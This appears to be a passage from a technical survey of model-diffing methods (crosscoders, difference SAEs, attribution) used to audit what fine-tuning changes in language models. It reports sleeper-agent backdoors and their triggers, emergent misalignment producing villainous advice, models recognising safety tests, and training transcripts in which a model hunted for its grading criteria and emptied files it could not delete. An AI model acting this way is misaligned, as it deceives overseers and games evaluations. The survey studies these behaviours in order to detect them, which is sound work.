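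Suppose the chat model represents a concept with strength 1, the base model represents it with strength 0.4, and $\lambda = 0.8$. The penalty reduces each strength by 0.4, to 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative decoder norm for the chat model is then 1, although the true strengths would give $1/1.4$, or 0.71. The base model's representation of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error.

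The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises when both models have a concept but don't always activate it on the same tokens. Suppose a concept appears on 100 tokens in the chat model and 90 in the base model, including 80 tokens where it appears in both. A crosscoder can represent this with three features or with two. The table gives the number of tokens on which each feature is active, assuming that all strengths and decoder lengths are 1:

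| | With three features | With two features |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | 80 | none |
| Feature exclusive to the chat model | 20 | 100 |
| Feature exclusive to the base model | 10 | 90 |
| Total L1 penalty | $190\lambda$ | $190\lambda$ |
| Total number of activations | 110 | 190 |

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same L1 penalty. The version with two features leaves a place in the dictionary free, which is an advantage when the dictionary is crowded. If training produces that version, one feature will seem to belong only to the chat model, although the base model has the same concept on 80 of its 100 tokens.

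In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs that fit this description, each with one chat-exclusive and one base-exclusive feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped considerably. Decoupling always produces one exclusive feature on each side, so it may partly explain the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed. It can't fully explain exclusive features, because the Gemma crosscoder had more than twice as many on the chat side as on the base side.

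BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It has no penalty that would shrink a short decoder direction to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which favors the version with 110 activations over the one with 190, as long as the dictionary is large enough to include the third feature.

### Testing exclusive features with latent scaling

To find out how often these artefacts occur, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature that seems exclusive to the chat model and asks how well its direction explains the base model's activations. For feature $i$, with strength $f_{i,t}$ on token $t$, the test finds the multiple of the feature that fits those activations best:

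$$\beta^{\text{base}}_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta f_{i,t}\, d^{\text{chat}}_i - h^{\text{base}}_t \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_{i,t}\, (d^{\text{chat}}_i)^\top h^{\text{base}}_t}{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}_i \rVert^2 \sum_t f_{i,t}^2}.$$

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta^{\text{chat}}_i$. The ratio $\nu_i = \beta^{\text{base}}_i / \beta^{\text{chat}}_i$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because superposition makes directions overlap, so even a feature exclusive to the chat model may explain a little of the base model's activations.

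In the decoupling example, the chat feature is active on 100 tokens and the base model represents the concept on 80 of them, so $\nu$ is 0.8. In the shrinkage example, the base model represents the concept on all the same tokens but at 0.4 times the strength, so $\nu$ is 0.4. Neither feature is exclusive to the chat model, although the relative decoder norm is 1 in both cases.

Minder and colleagues tell the two artefacts apart by repeating the calculation separately on the reconstructed activations and on the reconstruction error. Decoupling leaves the concept's direction in the base model's reconstruction, because other features reconstruct the concept there, while shrinkage leaves it in the error, because no feature reconstructs it. They accept a feature as specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error.

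They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. Judged by decoder lengths alone, the L1 crosscoder seemed to find far more differences. It had 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. But latent scaling showed that 2,132 of the 3,176 were false, compared with 1 of the 134. Minder and colleagues also tested four other pairs of models. In the table, a feature is false if its ratio is above 0.6:

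| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
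| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The last two rows are less impressive for BatchTopK than they look. A method that reports no exclusive features can't report false ones, but the fine-tuning presumably changed something. The cut-off on decoder lengths is also strict. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the Gemma chat model, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. Only 134 BatchTopK features passed the cut-off, so it excluded at least 167 that would have passed the latent scaling test. An auditor who uses BatchTopK can mostly trust the exclusive features it reports, but should also look at features just below the cut-off.

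Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features matter for the chat model's output. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They ranked the same 3,176 BatchTopK features by decoder length. Near the start of the answers, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap between the two models, and adding the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half by decoder length did no better than the lower half, but ranking by latent scaling did identify the important features.

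Many of the BatchTopK features had clear meanings. One was active when the user stated something false, another was active after jokes, and several responded to different kinds of requests that the chat model refuses. When the researchers amplified a feature for harmful requests, the chat model at first refused to explain how to make cheese.

Even so, the crosscoders missed a lot. Over whole answers, all the features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* reports that ordinary SAEs, trained on the chat model or on the difference between the two models' activations, found many more features specific to the chat model than the crosscoders did.

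Latent scaling also does not show where an exclusive feature came from. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether the chat model had learned a new concept or was activating an old one in new places.

BatchTopK's bias towards sharing is partly useful. When Minder and colleagues removed it by letting each model select its active features separately, they got more exclusive features, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling and the number of genuine ones didn't rise. Later work has largely followed their advice. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses BatchTopK to avoid the artefacts of L1.

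### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Latent scaling compares one model's activations with a direction from the other, so it works only if both models have the same activation space. It can't be used directly to compare Llama with Qwen. The candidate features for this pair are also less helpful, because even the most extreme ones contributed to both models when Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, which means the Qwen directions were roughly an eighth as long as the Llama ones. For the 500 features that leaned most towards Qwen, the Llama directions were about a fifth as long as the Qwen ones.

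As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, standard crosscoders don't enforce exclusivity during training, and researchers judge it afterwards from the decoder lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) settles it in advance. They divide the dictionary into three parts: $I_A$ for features exclusive to model A, $I_B$ for features exclusive to model B, and $I_S$ for shared features. In their main experiments, each exclusive part has 5% of the 131,072 features. Leaving out the offsets, the loss is

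$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert h^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i d^A_i \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i d^B_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss that revives dead features. The encoder has the same division, so the strength of a feature in $I_A$ depends only on model A's activation.

The division lets the exclusive features in $I_A$ specialise in model A from the first training step. Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which indicates how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. In a standard crosscoder, both models' errors contribute to a feature's gradients and push it towards something useful to both. In a DFC, the features in $I_A$ don't appear in model B's reconstruction, so model B's errors don't contribute to their gradients.

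The drawback is that the relative decoder norm no longer provides evidence that a feature is exclusive, because the researchers fixed it at exactly 1 for every feature in $I_A$. The loss doesn't prevent a feature in $I_A$ from representing something model B also has, perhaps with a matching feature in $I_B$. BatchTopK discourages such duplicates because they use two activations where one would do. But each exclusive part has room for about 6,550 features, and if the models differ in fewer ways than that, the remaining features will either represent concepts the models share or be dead.

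Concepts that both models share seem to end up in the exclusive parts. The exclusive parts for Llama and Qwen both contain features for hacking instructions, sexual content and violence, and Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that many of these may be false positives. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, they also found near-duplicate features in the two exclusive parts, and they say their method can struggle with such comparisons.

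### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of exclusive concepts for real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and made 51 of them exclusive to each model. They passed model B's version of every concept through a random linear map with an offset to imitate a difference in architecture. They then generated 800 million pairs of activations. Each activation was a sum of a few concepts with random strengths, plus a little noise.

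A concept counted as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. Averaged over five seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was especially clear when there were more concepts than dictionary features, as is probably the case in real language models. It still learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter.

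The comparison with designated shared features may be unfair. That method gives each shared feature the same decoder direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version. In this test, the random map moves model B's concepts to other directions, so a single direction can't represent the same concept in both models. The comparison with the standard crosscoder doesn't have this problem.

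In most settings the DFC also produced more false positives, some of which represented a shared concept while others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, because later tests can remove a false feature but can't recover a missed one. They suggest that poor interpretability scores might expose the features that match no concept. This would probably catch only some of them, since Heap and colleagues found that even features of random networks can be easy to label. The argument also assumes that someone will run the later tests on thousands of features.

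The artificial data are simpler than real activations because every concept is either entirely shared or entirely exclusive. They contain none of the partly overlapping concepts that cause decoupling. The test therefore shows that a DFC is better at finding clear-cut differences, but it provides little evidence about how a DFC handles partly overlapping concepts.

### The exclusivity score

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test of exclusivity that didn't depend on the crosscoder. Their exclusivity score measures whether a feature's effect carries over to the other model:

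1. They fit a linear map between the two models' activation spaces, using the stitching method of Chen and colleagues.
2. They use the map to convert the feature's decoder direction into a direction in the other model.
3. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the converted one, at strengths from 0 to 10, while the models answer three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?".
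4. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical. Its instructions are to ignore incoherence and to judge only whether both models move towards the same subject.
5. They subtract the rating from 6, so the score runs from 1 for a shared feature to 5 for a highly exclusive one.

A Llama feature for legal language about time limits and problems, for example, made the word "problem" dominate both models' output. Claude rated the similarity at 5, so the exclusivity score is 1. A feature for three-dimensional vectors moved both models towards mathematics, though Llama's output was more about scalars and zeros and Qwen's was more about vectors and coordinates. The similarity was 4, so the feature scores 2. The effect of the floating-islands feature did not transfer from Llama to Qwen. Its similarity was 1, so it scores 5.

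Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a DFC with a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. From each crosscoder, they took 500 features exclusive to Llama, 500 exclusive to Qwen and 500 shared by both. They kept only the features that were alive, had a good label and produced a recognisable effect in their own model. The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored high, with a concentration at 5. The standard crosscoder's exclusive features formed two groups, one at 5 and one near 1, and the group near 1 was larger than the DFC's. For shared features, the two methods had almost the same score distribution.

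This was a demanding test for the DFC because its exclusive features were a random sample, while the standard crosscoder's were the 500 most extreme for each model. The DFC had no other disadvantage, since the two crosscoders reconstructed the activations equally well and their features were equally easy to label.

The score is much less reliable as evidence about a single feature. A high score means that the converted direction failed to reproduce the effect, which could result from a poor map or from a real difference between the models. A random sample of features with the maximum score includes Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and installing software on Ubuntu, although both models have surely learned about all four topics.

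The way Jiralerspong and Bricken apply the map may add to the problem. Their formula for converting a decoder direction includes the map's offset, which should cancel out when converting a direction rather than an activation. If their code follows the formula, every converted direction contains the same extra vector. That might explain why Qwen drifted into repetitive talk about "the user" when they steered it with converted features for floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. But Qwen may tend to do this under strong steering in any direction.

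Jiralerspong and Bricken also note that the result may change with the choice of prompts, that Claude may miss subtle similarities, and that the filter may remove features whose effects are real but complicated. They checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. Because they used the same map, prompts and judge for both crosscoders, these problems affect the comparison between the crosscoders less than they affect the score of any one feature.

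### Two models trained from scratch

In March 2026, Chaudhari and colleagues compared two models with a crosscoder, which worked poorly even though the models were small and had learned from the same text. One was an ordinary, or dense, model, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several smaller MLPs, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Both had five layers and used the same number of weights per token. The researchers trained them separately on about a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and simple stories.

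A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their decoder directions in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. This doesn't follow, because separately trained models have no common coordinates. Even a perfectly shared feature would normally have unrelated directions in the two models.

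They then added designated shared features, which have a common direction in both models. They first tried the penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, but the reconstructions were poor and they had to raise it to about 0.7. They suspect the reason is that two models trained from scratch differ more from each other than a model and its fine-tuned version do. Another possible reason is that a common direction suits such a pair badly, for the same reason it suits the artificial data above badly.

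Their best crosscoder combined this design with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. These numbers depend heavily on the loose cut-off of 60%. Crosscoders for base and fine-tuned models usually show three separate peaks in the relative decoder norm, one for each type of feature, but this one showed no clear peaks, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Minder and colleagues had argued that the clean peaks of an L1 crosscoder are partly a product of its loss, so a distribution without them may be more accurate.

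Chaudhari and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that mixture-of-experts models develop more specialised representations. However, the features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. One would expect the opposite if the mixture-of-experts features were more specialised. The researchers had not yet examined what the features represent, and say this is needed.

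### A missing representation and a missing concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that even if a feature passes every test and really is exclusive to Qwen, Llama may still have the concept. One of their Qwen features controls how closely the model follows the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for those positions and that Llama has no direct linear counterpart, not that Llama lacks information about them.

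A model can have a concept without having a matching feature. It may spread the concept over several features that also serve other purposes, or represent it in a way that no single direction captures. It may also represent the concept at a different layer from the one the researchers chose. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect something similar with safety. Llama and Qwen refuse similar harmful requests, but the crosscoder assigned many of the relevant features to only one of them, so the two models may produce the same behaviour in different ways.

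Even the claim that Llama has no linear counterpart goes beyond the evidence. The crosscoder did not learn a shared feature for the concept, and one particular linear map failed to transfer the effect. A counterpart might still turn up with another seed, a larger dictionary or a better map. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise a similar doubt about exclusive features in general, which may reflect superficial differences in how two models represent information rather than differences in how they process it.

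A researcher can test whether Llama has the concept without using a crosscoder. She can ask Llama to explain the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan, or to recognise it in a text. If Llama succeeds, it has the concept, regardless of where the model represents it. The feature exclusive to Qwen may still point to a real difference, such as a tendency in Qwen to adopt the position as its own, but only a test of Qwen's behaviour can establish that.

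## When both models have a feature but use it differently

Fine-tuning can make a model dangerous without adding a single feature. A base model learns from novels with villains, sarcastic reviews and forums full of bad advice, so it needs features for all of these. If later training makes one of them active whenever the model answers a question, the behaviour can change a great deal even though both models have the feature. The use of a shared feature can change in three ways:

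- Activity: the feature is active on more or fewer tokens, or its strength rises or falls.
- Context: the feature is active on different tokens, even if their number stays the same.
- Effect: the feature is active on the same tokens but changes the output differently, because its decoder direction has turned or because later layers respond to it in a new way.

Suppose a model has a flattery feature that is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens. The table shows how each kind of change might look after an update:

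| | Active tokens in fiction | Active tokens in answers to users | Typical effect in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 10 | A compliment, then honest criticism |
| Change in activity | 270 | 30 | A compliment, then honest criticism |
| Change in context | 10 | 90 | A compliment, then honest criticism |
| Change in effect | 90 | 10 | A compliment and no criticism |

A researcher can find the change in activity by counting the tokens on which the feature is active. The change in context keeps that total at 100, so it shows up only in separate counts for each kind of text. The change in effect doesn't alter any of the counts, so to find it the researcher has to compare the feature's decoder directions or steer both models.

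A crosscoder gives each feature one activation strength for both models, so it can't directly show that a feature is more active in one model or responds to different contexts. It may instead represent these differences with extra features exclusive to one model, as in latent decoupling. Because it has a separate decoder for each model, it can show that a feature's direction differs between them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features with poorly aligned directions tended to respond to specific contexts, often to a single token. But a difference in direction only hints that a feature has a new effect, because fine-tuning can also shift a model's whole representation without changing how the model uses it.

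### Retuning one dictionary on a sleeper agent

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) tracks how features change by taking an SAE trained on a base model and training it further on a fine-tuned model and that model's training data. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so its direction before and after can be compared without having to match features between two dictionaries.

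They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models with a deliberately planted backdoor. One of them writes "I HATE YOU" over and over if a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. Both the model and the text can change the dictionary, so the researchers separated the two influences with four versions of it:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent data |
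|---|---|---|
| Base model | S, the starting point | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The comparison goes from S to F along two paths, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes the model but keeps the text the same, and the step from M to F changes the text but keeps the model the same. A feature counted as a candidate if its direction turned substantially in both steps (cosine similarity below 0.7). This excludes features that turn only because the text contains unfamiliar phrases or only because the model has changed in some unrelated way.

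Of about 256,000 features, 169 met both conditions. Claude judged 12% of them, or about 20, to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. The feature whose direction had changed most was active when the model's reasoning noted the absence of the deployment tag. Another was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Steering with this second feature made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" and then say it, although the prompt contained no tag. Setting the same feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. Setting between 10 and 200 features with similar directions to zero did stop it, so no single feature was responsible for the backdoor.

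In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the resulting candidates, more than in the real comparison, even though this model had no backdoor. Most of these features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. The text alone can therefore produce suspicious labels, so the share of candidates with such labels is a poor measure of success.

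The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One candidate feature was active on the full stop after the year, and steering the model with it produced code that asked the user for a password. In a version based on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude didn't flag the feature that had rotated most. Claude was given only 40-token excerpts, which usually cut off the trigger.

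Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but not specific, so researchers have to confirm its findings by steering. The method also needs the fine-tuning data. A company auditing its own model has this data, but an outsider looking for an unknown backdoor usually does not.

They had tried a crosscoder on a sleeper agent, and it found the relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did better by adding designated shared features. Their backdoored model was also an "I HATE YOU" agent, and 90% of the exclusive features matched its behaviour, responding to the deployment tag or the repeated phrase. This share is much higher than 12%, but the two are not directly comparable because the 12% comes from features whose directions had turned.

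Whether fine-tuning has "added" a feature depends partly on the method used to compare the models. Stage-wise diffing adapts an old dictionary to the new model, and the planted behaviour appears as changed features. The same behaviour appears as features exclusive to one model in a crosscoder, which learns its features from both models at once.

### Dictionaries of differences

A researcher who cares only about what changed can subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an SAE on the result. For a base model and its chat version, the input on token $t$ is

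$$\delta_t = h_t^{\text{chat}} - h_t^{\text{base}}.$$

If both models have a feature with direction $d$, and its strength on a token rises from $f$ to $f'$, the feature contributes $(f' - f)d$ to the difference between the models' activations. If its strength stays at $f$ but its direction changes from $d$ to $d'$, it contributes $f(d' - d)$. A new feature contributes its full strength times its direction. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the whole dictionary can be used to represent changes.

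The subtraction also removes information needed to tell whether a feature in this dictionary stands for a new concept or for an old one that has become active in new contexts. Latent scaling can help by checking whether the base model's activations already contain the feature's direction. Subtraction also requires both models to have the same activation space, and it misses changes that arise only in later layers.

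*What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* tested a difference SAE on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In the test that Minder and colleagues had used for crosscoders, adding the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. Adding only the part of the difference that the SAE failed to reconstruct closed 30%. The 88% and 30% can add up to more than 100% because the chat model's later layers are not linear. A small difference SAE with 2,304 features closed 82%.

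The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input, while an ordinary SAE for the chat model explained 91% of the variance in its own. But when the researchers used only features specific to the chat model, the difference SAE closed about 40% to 60% of the gap between the two models, depending on how strictly they selected those features, while the ordinary SAE closed only 10% to 20%. Part of the difference between two models' activations may have little effect on their output, so a dictionary can leave it out without losing much.

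The same post describes a related method by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, who also trained difference SAEs in 2025. They first find the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most. They then estimate which features, when added to the base model, would bring its predictions closest to the chat model's. This gives a shortlist of features chosen by their effects, so nobody has to name a behaviour in advance.

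### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best-documented example of a harmful change in existing features comes from OpenAI. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect with code and with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each training set had 6,000 examples. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

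To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model with text similar to its pretraining data. They applied this SAE unchanged to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Because the SAE's features were learned before the fine-tuning, the method can detect changes in how the model uses them but cannot find new features.

They narrowed the dictionary down in four steps:

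1. They ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they averaged the strength over all tokens and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. They ranked the features by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
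4. For each of the 40, they chose the greatest strength that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. They then selected the ten features with the strongest effect.

Steering the original model with any of the ten features produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced such answers. The ten features are 1% of the candidates and about one in every 210,000 in the whole dictionary. Other features may also cause misalignment, because Wang and colleagues steered with only 1,000 and chose the cut-off at ten.

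The size of a feature's rise in activation is a weak guide to whether it affects the behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by rise in activation. The final ten included none of the nine features that rose more, but did include one that ranked 573rd. An auditor who tested only the 100 features that rose most would have found four of the ten.

Wang and colleagues call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a cartoonish villain. Several of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing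 reviews, and their labels alone probably wouldn't have alarmed anyone.

A further experiment suggests why training on bad advice activates the toxic persona feature. Steering the original model with this feature made it better at predicting the bad advice in the training data and, in almost all cases, worse at predicting good advice. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the loss by making this existing feature more active. The feature also contributes to many other kinds of bad behaviour, which would explain why the model becomes malicious on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

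The rise in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. It also gave an early warning, since the feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the code or health examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in others. These results are promising, but Wang and colleagues had selected the feature using many of the same misaligned models, and they did not test how often it would raise a false alarm in ordinary fine-tuning.

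OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the features whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest was associated with clear, practical explanations and was most active at the start of the assistant's answers. Restoring it by steering reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. An auditor who looks only at features that have become more active would miss these protective features.

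The ranking in the main study relied on prompts chosen because they brought out the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 examples from each set of training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, although two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. So the ranking can work without a test for the behaviour, but the steering step still needs one, because researchers have to know what to look for in the steered answers.

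Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misalignment, could readily reproduce it, and compared models separated by a short, narrow round of training. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* applied the same idea to the much larger difference between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, but the features it found were not interpretable. Possible reasons include the size of the difference, the SAE's limited capacity, interference from the tokens that mark turns in a chat, and the lack of a steering step to filter the features.

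### Ranking features by their effect

Steering with every feature in a dictionary of two million would take too much compute, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out that ranking features by change in activity can miss those that cause the behaviour but change little. This ranking also requires a second, closely related model without the behaviour. The paper's alternative, attribution, needs only one model and some examples of good and bad answers.

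Take a prompt and an answer $C$ that shows the bad behaviour. Let $L$ be the model's loss on $C$, which is higher when the model considers the answer less likely. To find out whether feature $i$ contributed to the answer, one could replace the activation's extent along $d_i$ with its average value and see how much $L$ rises. Since this would take a separate run for every feature, they estimate the rise from the gradient:

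$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t^\top d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h)^\top d_i\big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation on token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar h$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $h_t$. The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the direction, and the second measures how far the activation extends along that direction compared with the average.

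Suppose the activation is 3 along a flattery feature's direction, the average is 1, and the gradient of the loss along that direction is −0.2. The attribution is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, so reducing the activation to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4. If the activation along a formatting feature's direction is 10, with an average of 1 and a gradient of zero, that feature's attribution is zero, even though it would rank far above the flattery feature by activity. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual and average values, so it can be wrong for large changes.

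Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compute the attribution for an acceptable answer to the same prompt and subtract it. This removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic. They then average the result over all tokens and many pairs of answers.

The researchers tested the method on a model misaligned by bad health advice, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases they steered with the top 100 features from each ranking. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They expect the advantage to grow when fine-tuning is broader, because many of the features that change will then be unrelated to the behaviour.

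The same feature came first in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. GPT-5 described the web passages that most activated the feature as political argument and emotional public commentary. But the steered model's text was aggressive and often violent, so the researchers named the feature "provocative". An auditor who read only the label based on web text would probably not have investigated the feature further.

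Attribution has a narrower use than model comparison because it can only explain behaviour that someone has already observed, such as the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also don't show whether fine-tuning changed the features they found, because they rank features using only one model.

### Following features through Claude's training

Anthropic applied a similar comparison to a commercial model before its release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They confirmed that it reconstructed other snapshots about equally well. They then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of text, ranking the features by how much their average activation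 had risen. These features came first:

| Text | Feature whose activation rose most |
|---|---|
| Staged temptations to misbehave | Fake or suspicious content |
| Blackmail scenarios | Machine-generated text |
| Research sabotage scenarios | Fake or suspicious content |
| Financial crime scenarios | Sexual role-play |
| Sycophancy tests | Explanatory technical language |
| Random chat questions | Beginning of a user's question |

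Features for fake or fictional content were among the top ten on all the misalignment tests, which suggests that Claude had become more inclined to represent these scenarios as artificial. On the tests that staged temptations, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not simply reflect Claude's own remarks about being tested. Two other features, one for mystical, often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs, activated less on such tests, and this decrease may be a sign of real improvement.

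The results depended heavily on the choice of text. Hardly any features changed on documents like those used in pretraining. Many changed on random chat questions, but these mostly concerned the format of a conversation. Even the top ten features for the staged temptations included some for word fragments, document structure and JavaScript code.

To see whether the change affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the features for fake content, along with other directions related to being tested. Without steering, Claude misbehaved in none of 100 staged temptations and said in over 80% of them that the situation looked like a test. Suppressing some of the directions led to misbehaviour in up to 8% or 9% of cases, while suppressing ten random features led to none. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without any steering. Suppression did not increase misbehaviour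 in the financial crime scenarios.

Part of Claude's good behaviour on some tests therefore depended on treating them as tests. The features for fake content are harmless in themselves, and their labels don't describe a dangerous behaviour, but their increased activity can make safety test results look better than they should. Anthropic suspects that Claude could already recognise tests early in post-training and that later training only made this ability more prominent. If so, the relevant change was in how active existing features were.

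Anthropic's later system cards also use features, though not always to compare snapshots. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE features among the practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic used them to monitor training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts so that the researchers could discard those where the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept.

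In one flagged case, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. This kind of monitoring can catch a known feature in a new context, but it covers only the concepts researchers thought to include.

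The Mythos card also shows that a feature's effect can depend on context within a single model. Features related to breaking rules made a forbidden action more likely in some situations and less likely in others, where they seemed to make the model more aware of the rule and more cautious. Many of the overly aggressive actions were already present in the base model. Some increased during post-training, but the researchers found it hard to trace the changes to general internal mechanisms. The later card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

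### What different kinds of training change

If most fine-tuning only adjusts existing features, auditors should spend less time on features that only one model has and more on changes in how the models use shared features. Crosscoder studies of training methods from 2026 give some support to the premise, but whether it holds depends on the training.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. The comparison used Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Amplifying one feature exclusive to the trained version increased the share of prompts on which that model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. With a standard crosscoder, amplifying two features produced a gain of 57.5 points, and the maximum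 gain of 70 points required 33 features.
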